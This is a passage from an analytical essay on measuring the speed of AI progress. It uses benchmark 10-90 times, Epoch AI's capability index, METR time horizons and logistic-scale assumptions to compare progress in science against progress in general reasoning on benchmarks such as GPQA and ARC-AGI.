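A single new record can't show whether the rate has changed. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for tasks completed half the time, but well within the margin of error. For tasks completed 80% of the time, it was on the trend or slightly below. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers whether the jump with Claude Mythos Preview came from moving to a larger class of model, in which case progress might slow again.

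Because the fit uses so few models, anyone reporting the rate should also list the record-setters, give the rate's interval, and show the results with each model left out in turn and with other reasonable starting points. For ECI before April 2024, that would mean reporting both 8.3 and 4.1 points a year for released models, depending on whether the series starts with InstructGPT or GPT-3.5.

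## Common scales for comparing different benchmarks

The 10-90 time is measured in months for every benchmark, but going from 10% to 90% may take a large gain in ability on one benchmark and a small gain on another. Researchers have tried two kinds of common scale to account for this. One gives each model a single score for ability, called latent capability, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The other rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

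### Capability, difficulty and slope

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates latent capability with one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which runs from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model half a unit below it scores 12%. With a slope of 8, the same two models score 98% and 2%.

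According to Epoch AI, a benchmark's slope reflects how widely its problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, and the slope is high. The slope is low when problems range from very easy to very hard, because the same gain adds only a few right answers. Scoring rules also matter, since all-or-nothing marking of ten-step tasks shortens the 10-90 time by about a quarter, as would a slope about a third higher.

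The equation can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 4. Model A scores 50% on the old one, model B scores 90% on the old one and 10% on the new one, and model C scores 50% on the new one. The log-odds of 90% are 2.2, so B is 2.2 / 4 = 0.55 units above A. By the same calculation, C is 0.55 units above B, so C is 1.1 units above A.

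### Fitting the equation to real scores

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and others came from outside sources, which often do not. The researchers excluded models tested on three or fewer benchmarks because they were too weakly linked to the rest.

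The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It estimates 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D the same, so the predicted scores don't change. They also don't change if we halve all the capabilities and difficulties and double all the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed the zero point and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 then has a predicted score of 50% on WinoGrande, and a model with a capability of 1 has a predicted score of 73%.

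On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so a year's progress is about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate doesn't depend much on which benchmarks go into the fit. The researchers refitted the model 100 times, leaving out a random part of the benchmarks each time. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

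They also checked whether the benchmarks that leading developers report inflate capability estimates. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared estimates from these with estimates from the rest. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size.

The equation has no term for guessing, so it will tend to underestimate the slopes of multiple-choice tests, just as ignoring the chance floor made GPQA's rise in log-odds look slower. The fit also counts each benchmark as one item, whatever its length, so splitting a benchmark into two halves would give it twice the weight without adding any information.

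### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with continually updated data and more convenient numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which fixes the conversion:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

In the paper's fit, those two capabilities are 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The frontier rate of 0.55 units a year becomes about 13 points a year, close to the 14 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The formula gives GPT-4 a score of 125.0, and Epoch AI's published value was 125.7. The two fits use different sets of scores, so their results should differ slightly.

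Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks for the index, and a model needs scores on at least four of them. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new scores can slightly shift a model's ECI even if nobody has retested it. The index has no maximum and its zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% better than one at 130. According to Epoch AI, only differences are meaningful, and a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

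Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, though its account of the method mentions none for science. A model with a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Because each index has the same overall level as the general one, they show which models are strong in a field better than they show whether the whole field is progressing faster.

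### How the slope sets the speed

The equation shows how two benchmarks can progress at different speeds while measuring the same models. Rearranged, it says that the log-odds of a score equal α × (C − D). Between 10% and 90% the log-odds rise by ln(81), or about 4.39, so capability has to rise by 4.39 / α. If capability rises by v a year, the time needed is

10-90 time = ln(81) / (α × v)

This is the earlier formula for a logistic curve, ln(81) / k, with k split into a property of the benchmark and a property of the models. The difficulty D doesn't appear in it, so scores on a harder benchmark start rising later but take no longer to rise. The choice of unit doesn't affect the result either, because a unit that doubled every slope would also halve v.

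| Slope | Gain in capability from 10% to 90% | Time at 0.45 units a year | Time at 0.55 | Time at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 units | 4.9 years | 4.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 1.1 units | 2.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 | 0.55 units | 1.2 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |

At the central rate, a benchmark with a slope of 8 goes from 10% to 90% in one year, and a benchmark with a slope of 4 takes two years. The models' capability rises at the same rate in both cases, but someone who compared only the score histories might conclude that AI was improving twice as fast at one subject as at the other.

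Two mathematics tests illustrate how much slopes differ between real benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data on models released up to September 2025, scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, rise from about 10% for models with an ECI near 129 to about 90% for models near 150. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the same rise occurs between about 95 and about 123. The rise therefore spans about 21 ECI points on Mock AIME and about 28 on GSM8K, which implies slopes of about 5 and just under 4 in the paper's units. These figures are rough, since models with the same ECI can differ by 20 percentage points or more on either test.

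At 14 points a year, models would take 1.5 years to cross Mock AIME's range and 2.0 years to cross GSM8K's. But GSM8K's range lies below the level of the first reasoning models, and the frontier of non-reasoning models rose by only about 6 points a year. At that pace, GSM8K's 28 points would take 4.7 years, so progress on Mock AIME would appear about three times as fast. The difference in slopes accounts for a factor of 1.3, and faster general progress in the later period accounts for a factor of 2.3. The gap could therefore arise even if models improved equally at both kinds of mathematics.

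The history of scores on a single benchmark reveals only the product of the benchmark's slope, α, and the yearly rise in the ability it measures, v. On GPQA, corrected for guessing, that product is about 1.31 a year. If general capability rose by 0.55 units a year, GPQA has a slope of about 2.4, and its scores would rise slowly as capability improves because its questions vary widely in difficulty. But the same history fits a slope of 4 and a separate scientific ability that rose by only 0.33 units a year. Distinguishing these explanations requires the same models' scores on several science tests, and some evidence on whether scientific ability is separate from general capability.

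### Evidence for a single ability

If one number per model is enough, models should rank in roughly the same order on every benchmark. Epoch AI compared model rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One passage of Epoch AI's write-up swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) The small gap suggests that a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in a different subject nearly as well as in the same subject. However, the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison doesn't directly test whether models rank similarly in science and reasoning.

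Correlations like these can be high even between unrelated skills, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose two skills have nothing in common, but developers improve both at the same steady pace, and each model's level in each skill typically differs from the trend by half a year of progress. The correlation between the two skills would be about 0.84 across models released over four years, but about 0.25 across models released within a single year. Epoch AI gives a similar warning and adds that some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common.

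Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further abilities. This method finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, with the largest on GPQA Diamond, so it looks like general capability. The second component is only borderline significant. It separates models that are good at working with tools and computers from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The paper calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models are at one end.

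The prediction errors of the single-ability equation show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than the equation predicts on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for 81% of the variation on average, so these specialities are real but fairly small.

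One dominant component doesn't establish that there is one underlying ability. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which a single ability raises performance everywhere, from a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. If that explanation is right, models may improve faster in one subject than another only because developers put more effort into it.

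In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used far more data, though mostly from open models rather than frontier ones. They analysed answers to individual questions from over 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks, and compared six possible structures for the abilities behind those answers. One general ability plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general ability alone. The average error fell from 0.23 to 0.21, and the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 90% to 95%. Something specific to each benchmark therefore affects the scores, but it could be the subject, the answer format or similarities between questions. Under every structure they tried, answers to some questions remained related in ways that the abilities didn't explain.

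### Science and reasoning as separate abilities

Human scores fit a single scale less well than model scores do. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single ranking by ability can reproduce both patterns. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four abilities per test-taker instead of one, and included nine human groups, from the average person to committees of experts.

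The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

- **Fluid intelligence:** ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a test of visual physics.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** chemistry and biology questions, the science subsets of GPQA, and FrontierMath.
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks such as those in SWE-bench Pro.
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests that models have largely saturated.

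In this index, science and general reasoning belong to separate abilities. Frontier models probably rank above every human group on the science axis and between the average person and experts on fluid intelligence. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version.

The separation relied on several assumptions. The table of scores was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as average people on every ability and set the program to favor results in which each new model in a family improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Models had passed the human groups in science by 2023, which the researchers think reflects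 the breadth of models' recall more than their ability to do research.

It is also unclear how far the split holds among AI models alone. Epoch AI's component analysis found no such split, but it used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later, which excluded ARC-AGI-1 (2019). The most likely explanation is that ARC puzzles measure something GPQA doesn't, and that the human data make this much easier to see. The "science" axis also isn't purely scientific, because FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks that define it.

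With separate abilities, the formula for the 10-90 time needs a separate v for each. Each ability then has its own arbitrary unit, so saying that science ability rose faster than fluid intelligence has no meaning until someone links the two scales. Human groups can serve as landmarks on both scales, but the distance from average person to expert may differ between them.

### Human working time as a common scale

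METR's time horizon avoids arbitrary units by measuring difficulty in minutes of skilled human work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, extended the measure from software to other subjects by using nine existing benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. The chance that a model completes a task is

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and c is the chance of guessing right. Apart from the guessing term, this is the Rosetta Stone equation with the logarithm of the time horizon as capability and the logarithm of task length as difficulty. The slope β gives the effect of length. With β = 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

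METR used existing results rather than running new experiments. Where a benchmark had results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups of tasks, METR estimated both h and β from them. For many benchmarks, only a total score was published, which isn't enough to estimate both. For these, METR assumed β = 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the time horizon h at which the predicted total score matched the actual one.

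An invented example shows how much rests on that assumption. Take a free-answer benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, one hour and four hours:

| Total score | Time horizon if β = 0.6 | Time horizon if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 90% | 19 hours | 200 hours |

The wrong slope changes the answer by half at 60% and tenfold at 90%, where both estimates are far beyond the longest task in the test. METR warns that its method can produce large errors away from a benchmark's typical task length. On METR's own tasks, where the full data were available for comparison, the approximate time horizons were usually within 25% of the originals.

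METR then fitted trends to the models that set records in each domain:

| Domain | Benchmarks | Frontier time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
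| Driving | Records of Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Mock AIME had one of the shortest doubling times, at about three months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It describes any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy, and some results, including the one for science questions, have specific problems.

The slope formula also applies here. If all the tasks in a free-answer benchmark take a person the same amount of time, the log-odds rise by β with every doubling of the time horizon. With β = 0.6 and a doubling every four months, the log-odds rise by 1.8 a year, and the 10-90 time is about 2.4 years. The 10-90 time would be longer if the tasks varied in length, so two benchmarks with the same doubling time can saturate at different speeds.

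The human times are often rough. For LiveCodeBench, a programming test, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. For MATH, he solved a sample himself, getting 24 of 28 right. GPQA has better data, since two experts recorded their time on each question. The choice of subjects may also be biased, because people tend to write benchmarks where they expect progress soon.

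### Where longer tasks aren't harder

The method requires that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. METR treated a time horizon as meaningless if β was below 0.25 for more than half the models on a benchmark. Below that value, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by less than about 1.28.

Video tests fail this condition. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those figures gives a time horizon of over 1,000 minutes. That number is a poor measure of ability, because a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments, and a person can skip to them. METR also found almost no relation between difficulty and the length of the relevant clips alone. Price also fails as a scale, since on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance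 programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

GPQA Diamond is a borderline case. Questions that took experts longer appeared to be clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo. The relation was weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gets most questions right, so METR left out the models for which length no longer predicted success. When METR instead assumed β = 0.6 for similar GPQA data, the time horizon appeared to rise faster than in the question-by-question results. The remaining failures of strong models may come from faulty questions or obscure facts, neither of which has much to do with how long an expert needs. For GPQA and Video-MME, METR suggests that the percentage of correct answers is a better measure of progress than the time horizon.

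This comparison barely covers general reasoning tests. METR lists ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that still lack human times and notes that some visual puzzles were deliberately built to be harder for AI than for people. If a model can complete hour-long software tasks but fails puzzles that take a person two minutes, its time horizon on puzzles is short, but that horizon could still be growing quickly or slowly. Measurements of human working time therefore don't yet show whether models improve faster at science or at general reasoning.

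### METR's measurements in 2026

METR still measures time horizons mainly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January. The new results, combined with the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, gave the same doubling time since 2019 as before, 196 days. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates.

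The newest models are too capable for METR's current tasks to measure reliably, so the time-horizon scale provides little information about the models that matter most to a current rate of progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running list of results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR added that notice on 8 May 2026, together with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and by September it had added no later model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models without a result.

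A time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the task, so someone already familiar with the work would often be faster. METR expects time horizons to vary by several powers of ten across all economically useful work.

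### The objection that no scale has equal intervals

A statement such as "0.55 units a year" assumes that a unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, as a degree is on a thermometer. *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The scores show which model is better, but the sizes of the gaps between them depend on the choice of equation.

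The Rosetta Stone data barely determine distances on the capability scale, because two curves that imply different distances fit the data about equally well. The Rosetta Stone paper compared a logistic curve with a clipped straight line, in which the score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100%. The straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve for 86.4%, and they predicted left-out scores about equally well. On the straight line, going from 50% to 60% takes the same gain in capability as going from 85% to 95%, but on the logistic curve the second step takes three times the gain of the first.

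One can also stretch the scale itself by replacing every capability C with e^C and adjusting each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score stays the same, but a steady rise of 0.55 units a year becomes growth of 73% a year. Only the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve shape on the original scale rules this out. The essay calls that assumption doubtful, since there is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all depend on ability in the same way.

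The choice of benchmarks can also distort the scale. Benchmark developers design new tests to separate current models, and the essay estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as high as earlier ones. Many of the newer benchmarks also focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit recent models. The essay suggests that part of the speed-up researchers date to 2024 may come from this shift in benchmarks more than from any change in the models, but it describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

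Minutes have a true zero and equal intervals, but the objection still applies to them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, the step between these two models was larger than all earlier progress in AI. If it is proportional to the logarithm of minutes, the step was about 1.3 doublings, after more than eight doublings between one minute and 293. The measurements don't show that the second description is right, though most people would find it more sensible. The essay adds that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case exponential growth in time horizons could correspond to steady growth in ability.

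Defenders of these scales can reasonably reply that the overall trend does not depend on the exact curve, a point conceded in the essay itself. A different curve would change where individual models fall on the scale, but the frontier would still rise fairly steadily, and the tests with random sets of benchmarks also gave similar rates. This is stronger support for the overall trend than for comparisons between distant parts of the scale.

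Another reply is that the scale predicts a separate measure. The Rosetta Stone paper compared its capability estimates with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and a straight line accounted for 85% of the variation. The log-odds of GPQA Diamond scores accounted for 75%, and the median for single benchmarks was 62%. At the line's slope, a gain of 0.55 units of capability a year corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon about every four months. This is evidence that both measures track something in common. It is weaker evidence that the scale's intervals are equal, because both measures use logistic curves and could be stretched in the same places.

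The most useful reply is to stop claiming that the scale measures general capability. Its unit can be defined as a fixed change in the odds of answering certain benchmark questions correctly, leaving open how that relates to usefulness or intelligence. The essay accepts that such a scale could have equal intervals if all the benchmarks had the same slope, but objects that skill at answering mathematics questions isn't the same as skill at mathematics. This distinction matters for predicting the effects of AI on research or jobs. The narrower definition is enough for comparing the speed of progress on two benchmarks, although real benchmarks don't all have the same slope.

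### What order alone can show

If the scales are reliable only for ranking models, claims about how much capability rose in a year, or that it rose twice as fast as before, are meaningless. Dates and durations remain valid. For example, stretching the capability scale doesn't change how many months the frontier took to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark.

The delay between models of equal ability also doesn't depend on which numbers the scale uses. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano, a small model released in August 2025, has almost exactly the same ECI as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long reasoning had in February 2025. The small model reached that level, 139 on the current scale, about five months later.

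The order of models by ability is sometimes enough to show which of two benchmarks covers the wider range of ability. Suppose the frontier passes 10% on benchmark X in January 2024 and 90% in December 2025, and on benchmark Y it passes 10% in August 2024 and 90% in June 2025. If both benchmarks depend on the same ability, Y's range lies entirely inside X's. Y therefore covers less ability than X on any scale that keeps the models in order, and some of the faster progress on Y must come from its narrower range.

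This argument doesn't apply to GSM8K and Mock AIME, because their ranges don't overlap. The estimate that GSM8K covers 28 points and Mock AIME 21 depends entirely on the points being equal in size. Comparisons are safer between benchmarks whose ranges frontier models crossed during the same period, because the same models produced both rises in score. These comparisons still assume that both benchmarks rank those models in roughly the same order, which is less certain for a science test and a set of ARC puzzles than for two math tests.

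## Science and general reasoning compared under different choices

In the simplest comparison, AI has progressed about five times as fast at general reasoning as at science. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 85% in ten months, while the best score on GPQA took 33 months to rise from 39% to 92%. Most other reasonable ways of measuring progress change the size of this gap, but a few reverse it.

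### Six score histories

Two of the GPQA scores below come from *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which compares models' results on GPQA with their results on programming tasks. The latest GPQA score comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test runs. The latest FrontierScience Research score comes from Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a page that collects results from papers.

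| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | Baseline at the test's publication | Wang and colleagues |
| | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 53.6% | Not a reasoning model | *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* |
| | July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87.5% | Developer's own run | Epoch AI |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | Extra computing per answer | *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* |
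| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Independent run, "xhigh" effort | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | Text-only questions | Phan and colleagues |
| | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | Full public test | *Nature* version of the exam's paper |
| | April 2026 | Leading model that month | 44.7% | Date of the report, not of release | Lee |
| | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | With tools | OpenAI |
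| FrontierScience Research | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% | "High" effort, 7 of 10 points to pass | Wang and colleagues |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 25% | "Xhigh" effort, same pass mark | Wang and colleagues |
| | May 2026 | Seed-2.0-Pro | 33.4% | Second-hand, date of the report | Wizwand |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | Program built for ARC, private tasks | Chollet and colleagues |
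| | December 2024 | o3 (unreleased version) | 75.7% | Semi-private tasks, 6 samples each | ARC Prize |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | Semi-private tasks | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | Semi-private tasks | ARC Prize |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private tasks, extra computing | ARC Prize |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | Semi-private tasks, "max" effort | OpenAI |
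| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | Best of all effort settings | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard harness, "high" effort | OpenAI |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness, "max" effort | ARC Prize |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter, "high" effort | ARC Prize |

These histories mix scores from different test conditions, though on GPQA it makes little difference who runs the test. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs, and for seven models, from Mistral Large to Grok 4, the two differed by at most 2.8 points. Reasoning effort had a larger effect on GPT-5.4, which scored 84.2% at its standard setting and 92.0% at "xhigh", a difference equal to about seven months of progress on GPQA.

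Newer models may already have beaten some of these records. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on HLE-Diamond, but that benchmark is a separate version of Humanity's Last Exam, so its scores don't continue the series above. On the same day, EconoTimes (2026) still reported Astra's September results for ARC-AGI-3.

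### The baseline: ARC-AGI-2 against GPQA

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and Google released the upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February 2026, 302 days or 0.83 years later. The gain in log-odds on ARC-AGI-2 was

ln(0.846 / 0.154) − ln(0.030 / 0.970) = 1.70 + 3.48 = 5.18

This is about 6.3 a year, which implies a 10-90 time of 0.70 years. GPQA's rate, corrected for guessing, was 1.31 a year, which implies a 10-90 time of 3.4 years. By this measure, ARC-AGI-2 scores rose 4.8 times as fast as GPQA scores.

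The starting score is the weakest part of the calculation. o3's 3.0% is only three or four right answers on 120 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 8% for o3 and from 77% to 90% for Deep Think. Depending on which ends of these intervals are used, the 10-90 time is between 0.5 and 1.0 years. Even the longest of these times is less than a third of GPQA's.

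The ratio also depends on the end date. If both series continue to Astra in September 2026, the implied 10-90 time rises to 0.95 years on ARC-AGI-2 and stays at 3.4 years on GPQA, so the ratio falls from 4.8 to 3.6. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 slowed near the top more than a logistic curve through the first two points would predict.

Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2 than on GPQA whether or not a logistic curve is used to measure the rise. On ARC-AGI-2, the frontier was below 10% in April 2025 and above 90% by 24 July 2026, so the rise from 10% to 90% took at most 1.3 years. On GPQA, GPT-4 was already above the 10% bar in March 2023, and the first score in the table above the 90% bar (92.5%) is from December 2025, so the rise took at least 2.7 years. If GPQA's ceiling were 93% instead of 100%, Grok 4 would have passed the 90% bar in July 2025, but the rise would still have taken more than two years.

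### Changing one choice at a time

The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time. The figures are the years the frontier took to go from a rescaled score of 10% to 90%, unless the row lists another unit.

| Choice | General reasoning | Science | Which is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA | 0.7 | 3.4 | Reasoning |
| Observed crossing dates instead of a curve | At most 1.3 | At least 2.7 | Reasoning |
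| Count from benchmark release to 90%, ARC-AGI-2 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 2.1 | Reasoning |
| Count from benchmark release to 90%, ARC-AGI-1 | Over 5 | 2.1 | **Science** |
| ARC-AGI-1, general-purpose models only | Under 2 | At least 2.7 | Reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-1, including programs built for ARC | Over 4 | 3.4 | **Science** |
| Percentage points a year | 99 | 19 | Reasoning |
| Share of errors removed a year | 89% | 52% | Reasoning |
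| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness (log-odds a year) | 12 | 1.3 | Reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness changed midway (log-odds a year) | 69 | 1.3 | Reasoning |
| Humanity's Last Exam instead of GPQA | 0.7 | About 2.7 | Reasoning |
| FrontierScience Research instead of GPQA | 0.7 | About 8, very uncertain | Reasoning |
| All three ARC versions as one test, from release | Over 6, unfinished | 2.1 | **Science** |
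| Allow for benchmark slope | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |
| Include unfinished tests (median) | Under 2 | At least 2.7 | Reasoning |

### The choices that reverse the order

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 looks very slow when counted from the benchmark's release. Chollet published it in 2019, and the best models passed 90% sometime between the o3 tests of December 2024 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 98% in February 2026. GPQA came out in November 2023, and the best models passed 90% on it about two years later.

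GPT-4 had already covered 19% of GPQA's usable range when the test came out, but language models could solve almost none of ARC-AGI-1 at its release. The total time for ARC-AGI-1 therefore includes the years before models reached the bottom of the scale. That wait was much shorter for ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. Models passed 90% on it within 16 months, so progress was still faster than on GPQA even when the count starts at release.

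Counting programs built for ARC has a similar effect on ARC-AGI-1. The 2020 competition winner had already scored 20%, so with these programs included, the rise from 10% to 90% took more than four years. Among general-purpose models alone, it took less than two years. ARC Prize's announcement of the o3 result reported a score of 5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 21 months later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%. Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was therefore slower or faster than on GPQA depending on which systems are counted.

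Excluding the programs gives the better comparison with GPQA, because the GPQA series contains no programs built only for that benchmark. ARC Prize also lists competition entries separately, and these can score surprisingly well without general ability. One award-winning entry that ARC Prize describes, the Tiny Recursive Model, has about 7 million parameters, very few by current standards, and scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another, CompressARC, had no training before it saw the puzzle it was solving and scored 20% to 34%.

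The effect of including such programs varies across the later versions. The Tiny Recursive Model scores only about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best competition entry of 2025 reached 24%, so including them barely changes the record of top scores. On ARC-AGI-3, including them could bring the top score close to the maximum soon after the benchmark's release. A copy of ARC Prize's community results in Hacker News' *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a harness with "maximum human intelligence" built into it, which scored 95.3% in April 2026, though an asterisk qualifies the score. A more general agent, OpenClaw, scored 5.2% a month later. Both results are for the public games, and ARC Prize warns in its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that it can't vouch for self-reported scores of this kind.

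The order also reverses when the three ARC versions count as one test. That test would have started in 2019 and would still be unfinished, since the highest score on ARC-AGI-3 is 62.7% with the Standard harness. But joining the versions makes scores drop even when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version, 90.4% on the second and 30.2% on the third.

Treating the science tests the same way removes the reversal. If Humanity's Last Exam replaces GPQA as GPQA saturates, the science series started in 2023 and the reasoning series in 2019, and neither is finished. Keeping the three versions of the reasoning test separate is more informative, but they aren't independent evidence, because the same organisation designed them all around the same idea.

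### The choices that change only the size of the gap

Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2 than on GPQA in every unit, by a factor of three to five. In raw points, ARC-AGI-2 rose 99 a year and GPQA rose 19, a ratio of about five. Rescaling scores to correct for guessing raises GPQA's figure to 26 and lowers the ratio to about four. Errors halved every 3.7 months on ARC-AGI-2 and every 11 months on GPQA, a ratio of three.

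**Harness.** Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3 than on GPQA with either harness. From Claude Opus 5 to Astra, the log-odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.36 in 41 days with the Standard harness, or 12 a year. With Astra's Provider Adapter score instead, the rate is 69 a year, which would take a score from 10% to 90% in about three weeks. Neither is a meaningful yearly rate, since each comes from two models tested six weeks apart. The harness does affect whether the test counts as finished, because only the Provider Adapter score is above 90%. The change can be abrupt. OpenAI reports that in one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness.

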